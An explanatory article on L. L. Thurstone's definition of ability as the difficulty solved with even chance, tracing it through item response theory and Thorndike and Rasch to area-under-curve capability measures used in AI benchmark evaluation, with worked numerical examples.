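# Thurstone's definition of ability by the difficulty of the problems solved, and its use in measuring AI capability

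## Scores, difficulty and ability: the terms

One way to define ability, in both psychology and AI testing, is by the difficulty of the problems a person or system can solve. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed such a definition in 1937: a person's ability is the difficulty at which that person has an even chance of completing a task, given unlimited time. Researchers who evaluate AI systems have built on this idea. They assign each task a difficulty, plot a system's success rate against difficulty, and measure its capability as either the difficulty at which success drops to 50% or the area under the curve. The curve and the area measure are later additions to Thurstone's definition.

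The more familiar practice is to report the percentage of correct answers, as AI developers do on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions. A percentage is easy to compute and compare, but it depends on both how good the system is and how hard the questions are, and it doesn't separate the two.

### Performance and ability

A system that solves 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of each. On a test where nine-tenths of the questions are hard, the same system scores 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%. Its score is lower only because the second test has a larger share of hard questions.

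An *item* is one question or task that a system either solves or fails. *Performance* is the success rate on a given set of items, so 60% and 36% are both accurate, each for its own set. *Ability*, which writers on AI often call *capability*, is meant to be a property of the system alone, a level on the scale of difficulty that doesn't change with the mix of items. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as latent, meaning that researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from successes and failures.

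Which of two systems scores higher can also depend on the mix of questions. Suppose we compare the first system, A, with a system B that solves 70% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones.

| Test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Half easy, half hard | 60% | 60% |
| Nine-tenths hard | 36% | 52% |
| Nine-tenths easy | 84% | 68% |

The two systems can tie, or either can score well above the other, even though each system's success rate on each kind of question stays the same.

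Real benchmarks produce gaps larger than these. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores of one language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, on four benchmarks whose makers present them as tests of reasoning. It scored 90.50% on GSM8K (school-level word problems), 61.80% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.10% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 13.30% on OlymMATH Hard. These scores don't give a single measure of how well the model reasons. Much of the spread comes from the questions, since a typical GSM8K item needs little reasoning and a typical OlymMATH Hard item needs a great deal. GPQA items need less reasoning than those of OlymMATH Easy, yet the model did slightly worse on them because they also need knowledge of the natural and applied sciences. A question can therefore be hard in several ways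 at once, which the simplest form of the theory ignores by using one number for difficulty.

An average is also a poor guide to any single item. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. Zhou and colleagues observe that this figure cannot be used to make an informed estimate of whether the model will solve a particular problem from that competition. In their 2025 preprint of the same title, they add that this remains so even if one problem is plainly very easy and another very difficult. Knowing a problem's difficulty does not help, because the average does not take difficulty into account. In the supplement to the published paper, Zhou and colleagues count a score as a capability only if the evaluation takes demands or difficulties into account. Many charts labelled "capability" do not meet this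 condition, because they plot percentages by benchmark.

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, similarly distinguish scoring from measuring, using a thermometer as an example. The height of the mercury is a score. People trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how mercury expands with heat. Benchmarks lack a similar account of how a system's ability and an item's difficulty together produce a right or wrong answer.

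### Difficulty functions and the two curves

Placing an ability on a scale of difficulty requires a *difficulty function*, a rule that assigns each item a number for how hard it is. The rule can be simple. For a memory test for rats, *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) used the number of scents the rat had to remember. For multiplication, the number of digits might work. Ability is then measured in the same unit as difficulty, in these cases scents or digits.

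*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) gives the example of a pocket calculator that multiplies correctly until the numbers exceed its digit capacity. If difficulty is measured by the number of digits, the calculator's ability is its digit capacity. This ability doesn't change with how often its owner types in long numbers, but its percentage of correct answers does.

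Few solvers go from success to failure at a single level of difficulty, as a calculator does, so researchers draw curves. They draw two kinds, both from a table with a row for each solver and a column for each item, in which 1 marks a success and 0 a failure.

The *item characteristic curve* plots the chance of success on one item against the solver's ability. For an ordinary item, the curve rises because more able solvers succeed more often.

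The *agent characteristic curve* comes from a single row. The researcher takes one system, sorts the items by difficulty, groups them into bands, and plots the share the system solved in each band. The curve normally falls as difficulty increases. Psychologists who test people call it a person characteristic curve, and Zhou and colleagues call it a subject characteristic curve.

Averaging a row of the table loses information. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues construct two agents that each solve 15 of the same 24 items (62.5%). One is reliable on the easy items but drops off sharply as difficulty rises, while the other fails about as often on easy items as on hard ones. The first agent's curve of success against difficulty is steep, which locates a limit to what it can do. The second agent's curve is nearly flat and hardly locates a limit, and it is fair to doubt whether a single level of ability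 describes that agent at all.

### The logistic formula

Item response theory, the branch of test theory that models success on individual items, usually describes both curves with one formula:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − h)))

P is the probability that the solver succeeds on the item, θ (theta) is the solver's ability, h is the item's difficulty, and a is a positive number that sets the slope. The constant e is about 2.718. Psychologists call this the two-parameter logistic model, after the two numbers that describe the item, h and a.

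Take a system with θ = 4 and a slope of a = 1.

- On an item of difficulty 2, θ − h is 2 and e^(−2) is about 0.135, so P = 1/1.135, or about 0.88.
- On an item of difficulty 4, θ − h is 0 and e^0 is 1, so P = 1/2, exactly 0.5.
- On an item of difficulty 6, θ − h is −2 and e^2 is about 7.39, so P = 1/8.39, or about 0.12.

The formula uses only the slope and the difference between ability and difficulty, so ability and difficulty can share a scale. A system with ability 4 has a 50% chance of solving an item of difficulty 4, and that difficulty is called the system's *50% point*.

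The same arithmetic for three systems, with the slope still at 1, gives a small table of probabilities.

| | Item of difficulty 2 | Item of difficulty 4 | Item of difficulty 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System of ability 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| System of ability 4 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| System of ability 6 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Each row, read from left to right, gives three points on an agent characteristic curve, and each column, read downwards, gives three points on an item characteristic curve.

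The slope, a, determines how sharply the probability of success falls as difficulty rises. With a = 3 and ability still at 4, the system solves an item of difficulty 2 with probability 0.998 and an item of difficulty 6 with probability 0.002, which is close to the calculator's sudden stop. With a = 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The curve is steepest at the 50% point, where it changes by a/4 per unit of difficulty, so with a = 1 the probability falls by roughly 25 percentage points per unit near that point. As a grows without limit, the curve approaches a single step.

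The slope can describe either an item or a system. In item response theory, each item has its own slope, which psychologists call its *discrimination* because a steep item separates solvers whose ability is just below its difficulty from those whose ability is just above it. A researcher who fits the formula to an agent characteristic curve instead estimates one slope for the system across many items. The two slopes agree if all items have the same slope; otherwise, the agent's curve combines items of different steepness, and the formula fits it only approximately.

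On a multiple-choice item with four options, even a solver with no relevant ability succeeds about a quarter of the time by guessing, which the plain formula does not account for. The usual correction is to add a floor c, which changes the formula to P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − h))). With c = 0.25, a solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds with probability 0.625 rather than 0.5. A 50% point from a multiple-choice test is therefore not comparable with one from a test of open-ended questions unless someone has corrected for guessing.

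To apply the formula to systems A and B, suppose that the easy questions have difficulty 2 and the hard ones difficulty 5. Rearranging the formula gives ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − h), where ln is the natural logarithm. For A, the easy questions give a(θ − 2) = ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 and the hard ones give a(θ − 5) = ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 3a ≈ 3.04, so A has a slope of about 1.0 and an ability of about 4.2. The same steps give B a slope of about 0.28 and an ability of 5. The calculation does not use the proportion of easy to hard questions. In practice, that proportion affects only the precision of the estimates, since a test with few easy questions measures the success rate on them less precisely.

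The slopes also explain why A leads on some tests and B on others. A's curve starts higher but falls faster, crossing B's near difficulty 3.8, so a test with more easy items favours A and one with more hard items favours B. If the slopes were equal, the curves would never cross, and the system with the higher ability would lead on every mix of items.

When all items have the same slope and guessing plays no part, the formula reduces to the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Truong and Koyejo prove that under this model the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability that a solver's answers provide. If the model holds, it is therefore sound to rank systems by their percentages on one shared test, which is the best argument for using the plain percentage. Comparing percentages from different tests still requires knowing the difficulties of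 the items. The model may also not fit a given benchmark, so Truong and Koyejo advise checking the fit before trusting an aggregate score.

### Where the difficulty numbers come from

The abilities of A and B rest on the arbitrary assumption that the easy questions have difficulty 2 and the hard ones 5. If the hard questions had difficulty 8 instead and every answer stayed the same, A's ability would rise from 4.2 to 6.3 and B's from 5 to 8. Ability therefore depends heavily on the difficulty function, even though it does not depend on the mix of items.

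A and B keep their order in this example, but changing the difficulty scale can also change the order. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues examined 419 computer programs that sort 150 iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals, and measured each flower's difficulty in two ways. One was the proportion of the flower's ten most similar neighbours that belong to a different species. The other was the number of yes-or-no questions a decision tree needs to classify the flower. Neither scale is obviously wrong, but the most capable program, measured by the area under the curve, was a neural network on the neighbour scale and a linear discriminant, a much older statistical method, on the decision-tree scale.

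Any claim about ability therefore depends on how difficulty is measured, and researchers have used four main methods. Some calculate difficulty from the task itself, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did for letter-series puzzles with a measure of computational complexity. Others estimate it from the results of other systems, usually together with those systems' abilities, so that an item counts as hard when only the most able systems solve it. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warn that such estimates are *population-based*, meaning that they may change when different systems take the test. The evaluation organisation METR uses the time a skilled human needs to complete a task, measured in minutes and hours. Zhou and colleagues use rubrics that describe how much of a given ability an item requires at each level from 0 to 5 and above, and have a language model rate every item against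 them.

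## Thurstone's 1937 definition of ability

Defining ability by difficulty requires a scale of difficulty, a required probability of success, and a rule for how long a person may take. In *Ability, motivation, and speed*, published in *Psychometrika*, Thurstone (1937) defined ability as the difficulty at which a person has a one-half probability of success given infinite time. He wrote in the abstract that motivation changes how fast a person does mental work but not the "altitude of performance", meaning the difficulty the person can reach. The abstract does not include a formula or specify a difficulty scale.

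The saying that more able people solve harder problems paraphrases Thurstone, but it leaves out two of his conditions: an even chance of solving the problem and unlimited time. Without those conditions, nobody could work out a number for a person's ability.

### Difficulty, time and the chance of success

Thurstone represented the relations between ability, motivation and speed with what he called a psychometric surface. For one person, the surface has difficulty and time as its horizontal axes, and its height is the probability that the person has completed a task of a given difficulty by a given time.

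At a fixed difficulty, the probability of success can only rise with time, because anyone who has finished by the tenth minute has also finished by the twentieth. It eventually levels off, close to 1 on an easy task and lower on a hard one, because there are tasks the person would never complete. At a fixed time, the probability falls as the tasks get harder. The probabilities of success with unlimited time form a falling curve against difficulty, and the person's ability is the difficulty at which this curve passes through one half.

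A small formula helps here, though it is an illustration and not Thurstone's own. Take a person whose 50% difficulty is h = 5, and suppose that on tasks of this difficulty the probability of success by time t is

0.5(1 − e^(−rt/5))

where r is the person's rate of work. The exponential term starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0, so the probability starts at 0 and climbs towards 0.5.

| Time allowed | Success at r = 1 | Success at r = 2 |
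|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Reaching 0.4 requires the exponential term to fall to 0.2, which happens when rt is about 8. A person working at r = 1 needs about 8 units of time, and one working at r = 2 needs about 4. Doubling the rate halves the time but leaves the limit at 0.5. If motivation acts only through r, as Thurstone's abstract implies, a keen person and a bored one approach the same limit.

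The same illustration explains why Thurstone defined ability at infinite time. Let the plateau follow the logistic formula with ability 5 and slope 1, and replace the 5 in the exponent with the task's difficulty h. If everyone stops after 5 units of time, the person working at r = 1 has an even chance of success at difficulty 4.1 and the person working at r = 2 at difficulty 4.7, although both have ability 5. A third person with ability 4.6 who works at r = 3 has an even chance at difficulty 4.5, and so ranks above the first person, who is more able. With 20 units of time, the three difficulties are 5.0, 5.0 and 4.6, and the ranking is correct.

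### Speed and level in experiments

Psychologists call the difficulty a person can reach *level*, to distinguish it from speed. *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* (Kyllonen and Zu, 2016) reviews about seventy years of research on whether the two are really different. In the first key study, from 1945, students took paper tests, switched to a pencil of a different colour after a set time, and kept working until they finished. This gave each student a score within the time limit, a score without one, and a time to finish. The analysis found separate factors for speed and level, and scores within the time limit correlated with both.

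David Lohman's experiments, which Kyllonen and Zu describe, come closest to measuring the surface. He gave people mental rotation problems (deciding whether two drawings show the same object rotated) under a range of deadlines, and fitted each person's chance of a correct answer as a curve over time. The curve has a starting time, a rate of rise and an asymptote, which is the level where extra time no longer improves accuracy. Less able people had lower asymptotes, particularly on problems that needed more rotation. So the plateau exists and differs between people, at least for this kind of task.

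Speed and level aren't wholly independent, however. Oliver Wilhelm and Ralf Schulze gave reasoning tests under two time limits, one 2.5 times as long as the other. Separate measures of processing speed correlated 0.49 with results under the short limit and 0.34 with results under the long one. The surface would lead us to expect speed to matter less when there is more time. The correlation may have remained at 0.34 because the longer limit still held some people back, or because quick people also tend to reach higher levels.

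Examiners cannot offer infinite time, so they must decide how much is enough. Under a 1951 definition, a test is completely unspeeded if extra time would change nobody's standing. Some ordinary tests seem to come close. Researchers found little or no difference in results when they gave students 23 questions instead of 35 in the same 30 minutes on experimental sections of the SAT, the American college entrance test.

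Other tasks may have no final plateau. Kyllonen and Zu mention people who tried to recall the names of their high-school classmates and were still producing new ones after nine hours. They argue that by then the task had changed from recall to problem solving, and they conclude that an unlimited test probably measures something other than what its makers intended. If they are right, the condition of infinite time works only where success levels off before the task changes.

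*On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* offers a way round the difficulty. In a test without a time limit, ability corresponds to a person's effective ability at infinitely low speed. For a test with a limit, the examiner can state an intended speed, such as one that gives people a 90% chance of finishing, and define the target ability as effective ability at that speed. This definition no longer separates ability from speed, as Thurstone's did, but it gives the examiner something observable. Evaluators of AI systems make a similar choice when they set a computing budget.

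### Motivation and giving up

Thurstone's claim that motivation does not change the limit holds in the illustration because motivation could change only r. But people also give up. If the person working at r = 1 stops after 4 units of time, their chance of success on tasks of difficulty 5 stays at 0.28 however long the examiner waits, and the results would put their 50% point below 5.

Whether motivation can lower the limit depends on what "in infinite time" means. If it means that the person works forever, low motivation can't lower the limit by making them quit, because the definition rules quitting out. If it means only that the examiner sets no time limit, a person who loses interest does have a lower limit, and the claim that motivation doesn't lower it looks false for many people. Research on low-stakes tests supports this doubt. *Data From a Validation Study of Two Psychometric Models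 on Test-taking Behavior* cites consistent findings that behaviour during such tests affects the results, and lists disengagement and guessing among the behaviours that researchers have modelled. *Response to Difficulty Drives Variation in IQ Test Performance* links IQ test scores to slow, careful and sustained effort, which it distinguishes from general processing speed. On that account, effort affects which problems a person solves as well as how soon they solve them.

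Yi-Hsuan Lee and Zhiliang Ying built a statistical model to estimate, from a test with a time limit, how people would do with unlimited time. As Kyllonen and Zu describe it, the model assumes that each person either would or would not solve a given item with unlimited time, and that the probability of solving it follows the logistic formula. People who would solve the item need a certain amount of time to do so, and everyone has a time at which they give up. A correct answer means that the person solved the item before giving up. A wrong answer can come from someone who would never have solved it or from someone who gave up too soon. In the illustration, 60% of attempts at r = 1 have failed by time 8. Five-sixths of these would fail even with unlimited time, and the rest would succeed with more time.

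This model uses Thurstone's definition of ability, but estimating ability from real answers also requires assuming that when people give up is unrelated to their ability or the item's difficulty. Tancoš, Chvojka and colleagues (2023) found evidence against this assumption in *Faster ≠ Smarter*, a study of 514 Czech schoolchildren, about ten years old on average, who played a game of 29 balancing puzzles with no time limit on any puzzle. On the moderately and very difficult puzzles, children with higher ability took longer before giving a wrong answer. Children of every ability spent the most time on puzzles that matched their level and less on those far above or below it.

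*A Psychometric Perspective on the Associations between Response Accuracy and Response Time* reports the same pattern among 5,929 people who took a 75-item mathematics test for college placement. They took longest on items where their chance of success was near 0.5, perhaps because people work longer where they expect it to help. This suits Thurstone's definition, because people seem to try hardest near the point where he measured ability. Failures on much harder items are weaker evidence, because many people may have given up on those items early.

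Thurstone suggested experiments, and Lohman's method would allow a direct test of whether motivation changes only the rate at which a person's curve rises. A researcher could fit each person's curve twice, once with a reward for correct answers and once without. If motivation changes only the rate, the two curves will rise at different speeds to the same asymptote. The result would also be relevant to testing AI systems that perform below their ability.

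### Thorndike's altitude, width and area

The word "altitude" in Thurstone's abstract had an earlier history. The American psychologist Edward L. Thorndike had used it in *The Measurement of Intelligence*, in which Thorndike (1927) treated the difficulty, the range and the speed of intellectual work under separate headings and compared their importance. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *From Tasks to Tests*, quotes his definitions:

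- Altitude is the difficulty at which a person reaches a given percentage of success.
- Width is the percentage of successes at one altitude, or the average over a series of altitudes.
- Area is the total number of tasks done correctly, or that total as a percentage of the whole list.

A hypothetical test might have ten tasks at each of seven levels, where level 1 covers difficulties from 0 to 1, level 2 covers 1 to 2, and so on.

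| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, out of 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The person's altitude is level 4 if the required success rate is 50%, and level 3 if it is 80%. The width at level 3 is 80%. The area is 35 tasks, or 50% of the list.

Thurstone's definition of ability matches Thorndike's definition of altitude, except that it fixes the percentage of problems solved at 50 and removes the time limit. Fixing the percentage gives each person a single ability, whereas Thorndike's definition gives a person a separate altitude for each percentage.

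Thorndike's area is the number of tasks a person solves, which differs from the later measure of the same name, the area under the agent characteristic curve. If the examiner adds ten more level-1 tasks and the person solves them all, Thorndike's area rises from 35 tasks to 45, and from 50% to 56% of the list, while the altitude stays at level 4. It is therefore a measure of performance, like the percentage scores on benchmarks. The later measure adds up the success rates at each level, here 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 3.5, and the ten extra tasks don't change it. The result is in units of difficulty, and in this example it equals the midpoint of level 4. The two areas are proportional only when every level has the same number of tasks.

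### The scale of difficulty, from Thurstone to Rasch

In the 1920s, Thurstone had already developed a way to place test items on a scale, which Engelhard describes in *Thorndike, Thurstone, and Rasch*. Thurstone assumed that ability in any age group follows a normal distribution, and he located each item by the share of the group that solved it. An item that half the group solves lies at the group's average, and one that only 16% solve lies one standard deviation above it. Older groups solve more of the same items, so he joined the groups' scales by requiring each item to have the same position whichever group attempts it.

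Suppose that half of a younger group solves item X and 2% solves item Y, while 84% of an older group solves X and half solves Y. If the younger group's average is set at 0 and its standard deviation at 1, X lies at 0 and Y at about 2. For the older group, Y lies at the average and X one standard deviation below it, so that group's average and standard deviation must both be about 2.

Thorndike's earlier method allowed for different averages but assumed the same spread in every group. With the same figures, it places X at 0 when calculated from the younger group and at 0.5 from the older group, and Y at 2 and 1.5 respectively. Engelhard reports that Thurstone criticized the method because an item's difficulty fluctuated in this way from one age to another, so the scale had no constant unit.

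Thurstone's scale still has an arbitrary zero and unit and assumes normal distributions. It also needs groups of people, even though the 1937 definition mentions only one person. Two later works moved the theory towards the individual. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, distinguished a test score from the ability behind it, and showed that the relation between them depends on the difficulties of the items and on how the items correlate. In 1960, Georg Rasch published the model named after him. He required that comparisons between people not depend on which items they took, and that comparisons between items not depend on who attempted them. Engelhard describes three successive adjustments, in which Thorndike corrected for differences in average, Thurstone also corrected for differences in spread, and Rasch added a model of how each person responds.

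Rasch's model includes Thurstone's 50% point, as the logistic formula does generally. It omits his condition on time because the formula has no term for time, so a researcher who applies the model to a timed test estimates ability under the test's time limit.

The models also do not specify what a probability of one half means for one person, who, given unlimited time, either completes a particular task or does not. The usual interpretation is that the person would complete half of a large set of equally difficult tasks. This requires the tasks to be interchangeable. According to *The Rasch Model derived from E.L. Thorndike's (1904) Criteria*, Thorndike made the same demand in 1904, when he criticised a well-known spelling test because its words were not equally hard. He held that one should call things equal only if swapping them makes no difference.

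### Why one half

A person who fails half the problems at some difficulty has hardly mastered that difficulty. Zhou and colleagues warn in their preprint that an ability of 4 does not mean success on most items of difficulty 4. One could ask why the definition doesn't require a higher success rate, such as 80%.

One reason is that an error in the observed success rate changes the estimated difficulty least at the 50% point, where the curve is steepest. With a slope of 1, an error of 5 percentage points moves the estimate by about 0.2 at the 50% point and about 0.3 at the 80% point. The 50% point also doesn't depend on the slope, a, whereas the 80% point lies ln(4)/a (about 1.39/a) below it.

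Test makers choose a criterion other than 50% when they have a reason to. *The competent Computational Thinking test (cCTt)* (2023) uses 62% to sort pupils in grades 3 to 6 into proficiency levels. To meet this criterion on an item of difficulty b and slope a, a pupil needs an ability of b + ln(0.62/0.38)/a, which is about 0.49 above the item's difficulty when the slope is 1. A pupil who has just entered a level should solve 62% of its easiest items, 42% of its hardest and 52% overall. With a criterion of 50% and levels of the same width, that pupil would solve only about 40% of the level's items, and it would be odd to say that the pupil had reached the level.

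When all the solvers' curves have the same slope, changing the percentage shifts every solver's ability by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. When the slopes differ, the ranking can change. Systems A and B from the earlier example have 50% points of 4.2 and 5, so B is more able by Thurstone's definition. But A's curve is much steeper. A solves 80% of problems at difficulty 2.8, while B solves 80% only at a difficulty of about 0.1, so anyone who needs dependable results would pick A. Using 50% is a good convention for measuring precisely, but it doesn't determine which system is better for a given use.

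Thurstone's definition uses a single point on the curve, the 50% point. In 2017, Hernández-Orallo called this curve the "agent characteristic curve". Zhou and colleagues also start from the 50% point, but then redefine ability as the area under the curve, partly so that the definition still applies when nobody has fitted a formula to the results.

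## The area under an agent's characteristic curve

A real curve of success against difficulty can cross 50% several times or never reach it, so it may not have a single 50% point. For this reason José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, proposed measuring capability by the area under the curve. He defined the measure in *I.G.* (2018), an informal technical report, and he and his colleagues applied it to people, other animals and AI systems in a 2021 paper in *Scientific Reports*. Thorndike had used "area" for a different measure, the number of tasks solved.

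### The definition

Let ψ(h) be the share of items of difficulty h that a system solves. Its capability Ψ is the integral of this share over all difficulties from 0 upward:

Ψ = ∫₀^∞ ψ(h) dh

A share has no unit, so the area is in units of difficulty. Real results give only a few points on the curve, so the researcher joins them with straight lines and adds up the areas of the strips underneath.

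Hernández-Orallo and colleagues considered using the place where the curve falls most steeply, which for a logistic curve is the 50% point. They rejected it because real curves are seldom smooth, and a fitted formula may describe them badly. An invented example shows the trouble:

| Difficulty | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |

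The straight lines joining these points cross 50% five times, first near difficulty 1.7 and last near 8.8. A researcher could still fit a logistic curve to the points and get a single 50% point, but that number would depend heavily on a formula that plainly doesn't fit the system's results. The area is 5.8, and computing it doesn't require a formula for the curve's shape.

### When the area equals the 50% point

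For a logistic curve, the area nearly equals the difficulty at the 50% point, because the curve is symmetric about that point. The amount by which the success rate falls short of 1 at a given distance below the point equals the success rate at the same distance above it. These differences cancel, leaving roughly the area under a step that drops from 1 to 0 at the 50% point.

The cancelling is incomplete because difficulty starts at 0. Part of the shortfall would lie below 0, where nothing is counted, while the excess on the right runs on without limit. The exact area comes from integrating the formula. The function −(1/a) ln(1 + e^(−a(h − θ))) has the logistic curve as its derivative. It tends to 0 as h grows, and at h = 0 it equals −(1/a) ln(1 + e^(aθ)), so

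Ψ = (1/a) ln(1 + e^(aθ)) = θ + (1/a) ln(1 + e^(−aθ))

The last term is the amount by which the area exceeds the 50% point.

| 50% point θ | Slope a | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4.0002 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.02 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 |

The difference is negligible when the curve is steep and its 50% point lies well above 0, but it matters for weak systems and flat curves. The row with a slope of 0.28 is system B from the first section, whose area exceeds its 50% point by 0.8. Hernández-Orallo's 2018 report gives the equality for symmetric logistic models without these conditions, so the equality is best read as an approximation for curves that are close to 1 at difficulty 0.

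### A mean and a median

Another way to relate the two measures works for any curve that only falls as difficulty increases. Suppose the items form ladders, each running from easy to hard, and the system solves every item on a ladder up to some limit and none above it. The success rate at difficulty h is then the share of ladders on which the system's limit is above h.

Suppose a system is tested on five ladders of increasingly difficult problems, and the hardest problems it can solve on them have difficulties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15. Its success rate is 1.0 up to difficulty 1, 0.8 from there to 2, 0.6 to 3, 0.4 to 4, and 0.2 to 15. The area under the curve is 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 × 11 = 5, which is the mean of the five difficulties. The curve drops through one half at 3, which is their median.

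This holds generally, since the mean of any quantity that can't be negative equals the integral of the probability that it exceeds h. So the area is the mean difficulty at which the system gives out, and Thurstone's 50% point is the median. (Real items don't come arranged in ladders, but every falling curve could have arisen from some set of them.)

The area is a mean and the 50% point is a median, so the same improvement can affect them differently. If the system climbed its best ladder to 50 instead of 15, the area would rise from 5 to 12 and the 50% point would stay at 3. A narrow speciality can therefore raise the area a lot without any change in performance on the other four-fifths of the items. If the system instead improved on its two weakest ladders, from 1 and 2 to just under 3, the area would rise by nearly 0.6 and the 50% point would again stay at 3.

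### Two systems that change places

The area under the curve and the 50% point can rank two systems differently. Suppose system C solves every item up to difficulty 4 and none beyond, while system D solves 45% of the items at every level from 0 to 10 and none above 10. C has an area of 4 and a 50% point of 4. D has a larger area, 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, but its curve never reaches 50%, so it has no ability on this scale by Thurstone's definition.

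Whether C or D is more able depends on which difficulties matter. C is the better choice for work of difficulty 3, where it never fails, and D is better for work of difficulty 8, none of which C can do. D is more attractive still if it's easy to check answers and discard the bad ones, because D can solve a range of problems that C can't.

D would also lose its lead to C if its curve dropped to 0 at difficulty 8 instead of 10, because its area would then be 3.6. With five items at each of ten levels, D's estimated area has a standard error of about 0.7, so either agent could easily come out ahead in a real test of that size.

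As with systems A and B, the disagreement arises because the curves cross. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) describes the same situation for two agents, one better at difficulty 3 and the other at difficulty 7, and gets a single number by taking a weighted average across difficulties. One system leads under every choice of weights only if its curve never falls below the other's. The area gives every unit of difficulty the same weight. Equal weighting is a reasonable default when nobody knows which problems will turn up, but it isn't neutral.

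*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) objects to average scores because they don't distinguish a system that fails only on trivial tasks from one that fails only on the hardest. The objection is right, and it also applies to the area. A system that solves only the items between difficulties 6 and 10 has an area of 4, the same as C's.

### Conditions on the area

**The area must be finite.** If a system keeps solving even 1% of items however hard they get, the area is infinite. Hernández-Orallo's 2018 report suggests either setting a maximum difficulty or counting an item as solved only when the system's expected result on it reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 70%, the system would have to get the item right at least seven times in ten.

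The lower end of the scale needs an assumption as well. In the 2018 report, the average human curve on the C-test, a letter-series test, has an area of 9.86. The calculation assumes complete success below difficulty 7 and complete failure above 14, so 7 of the 9.86 units come from the assumption about easy items and only 2.86 from difficulties between 7 and 14. The assumption is sensible for adults solving easy letter series, but it would need checking for a machine, because an evaluator might be looking for failures on easy items.

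**The area must exclude successes by chance.** If C takes a test of four-option questions with difficulties from 0 to 10, it still solves everything up to 4 and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly, which adds 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. Its area rises from 4 to 5.5, though its ability is unchanged. An equally able system that leaves those harder questions blank stays at 4.

Guessing also distorts the 50% point. D guesses right on a quarter of the 55% of items it can't solve, so its success rate rises from 45% to about 59% at every level. Its curve now stays above one half up to difficulty 10, so it appears to have a very high 50% point when before it had none. The usual correction replaces each success rate p with (p − 0.25)/0.75, which returns C's area to 4 and D's rate to 45%. The correction assumes that the system guesses blindly, which isn't true of a system that can rule out one or two options.

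**The difficulty scale must have meaningful steps.** Stretching or squeezing the scale changes every area, even if the items stay in the same order, and it can change which system leads:

| Scale | Area of C | Area of D |
|---|---|---|
| Original difficulty h | 4 | 4.5 |
| Squared, h² | 16 | 45 |
| Logarithmic, log₂(1 + h) | 2.3 | 1.6 |

On the logarithmic scale, the step from 4 to 10 shrinks relative to the step from 0 to 4, so C has the larger area. Stretching part of the scale gives that part more weight, so it can change the order of two systems only if their curves cross.

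The 50% point has the advantage of ranking the systems in the same order under any rescaling that keeps the items in order, as a median does and a mean may not. If C's 50% point is 4 on the original scale, it is 16 on the squared scale and 2.3 on the logarithmic one, and every other system's 50% point is converted in the same way.

Hernández-Orallo acknowledged the problem in 2018, using a change to logarithms as his example, and wrote that the area means more when difficulty is measured in units that can be added. The number of scents to remember is arguably such a measure, because eight scents are twice as many as four. If difficulty is instead graded from "easy" to "very hard", the area depends on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the grades.

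### The area and the average score

On a test with the same number of items at each of several evenly spaced difficulty levels, the area is the average score multiplied by the length of the scale. With ten items at each of ten levels, C scores 40% and D scores 45%, so their areas are 4 and 4.5.

An uneven test can change an agent's score without changing its area. If 70 of 100 items are below difficulty 4 and the other 30 are above it, C scores 70% and D still scores 45%, but their areas remain 4 and 4.5. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that this stability requires the evaluator to understand how capability and difficulty together produce the observed results. For the area, the evaluator needs at least a difficulty function that can be defended.

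Researchers gain little from computing an area when the test is already balanced across difficulties, but much more when most items are clustered at one end of the difficulty range.

### Spread and generality

C and D have similar areas but are very different, so the area alone isn't enough to describe them. Hernández-Orallo (2019) explains in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* why the variance of a system's results doesn't work as a second number. When every item is either right or wrong, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the average score, so it adds no information to the average. In the 2018 report, three simulated agents all have areas of about 10.5 and a variance of 0.24, even though their curves fall at very different rates.

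Hernández-Orallo's alternative, which he called *spread*, uses the positions of the successes on the scale. It takes a second integral:

M = ∫₀^∞ h ψ(h) dh

Each success rate now counts in proportion to the difficulty at which it occurs. Dividing M by the area gives the average difficulty of the system's successes. For a clean step this average is half the area, since the successes lie evenly between 0 and the edge. For any other curve it is larger. Spread measures the excess, and generality is its reciprocal:

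S = √(2M − Ψ²)  and  Γ = 1/S

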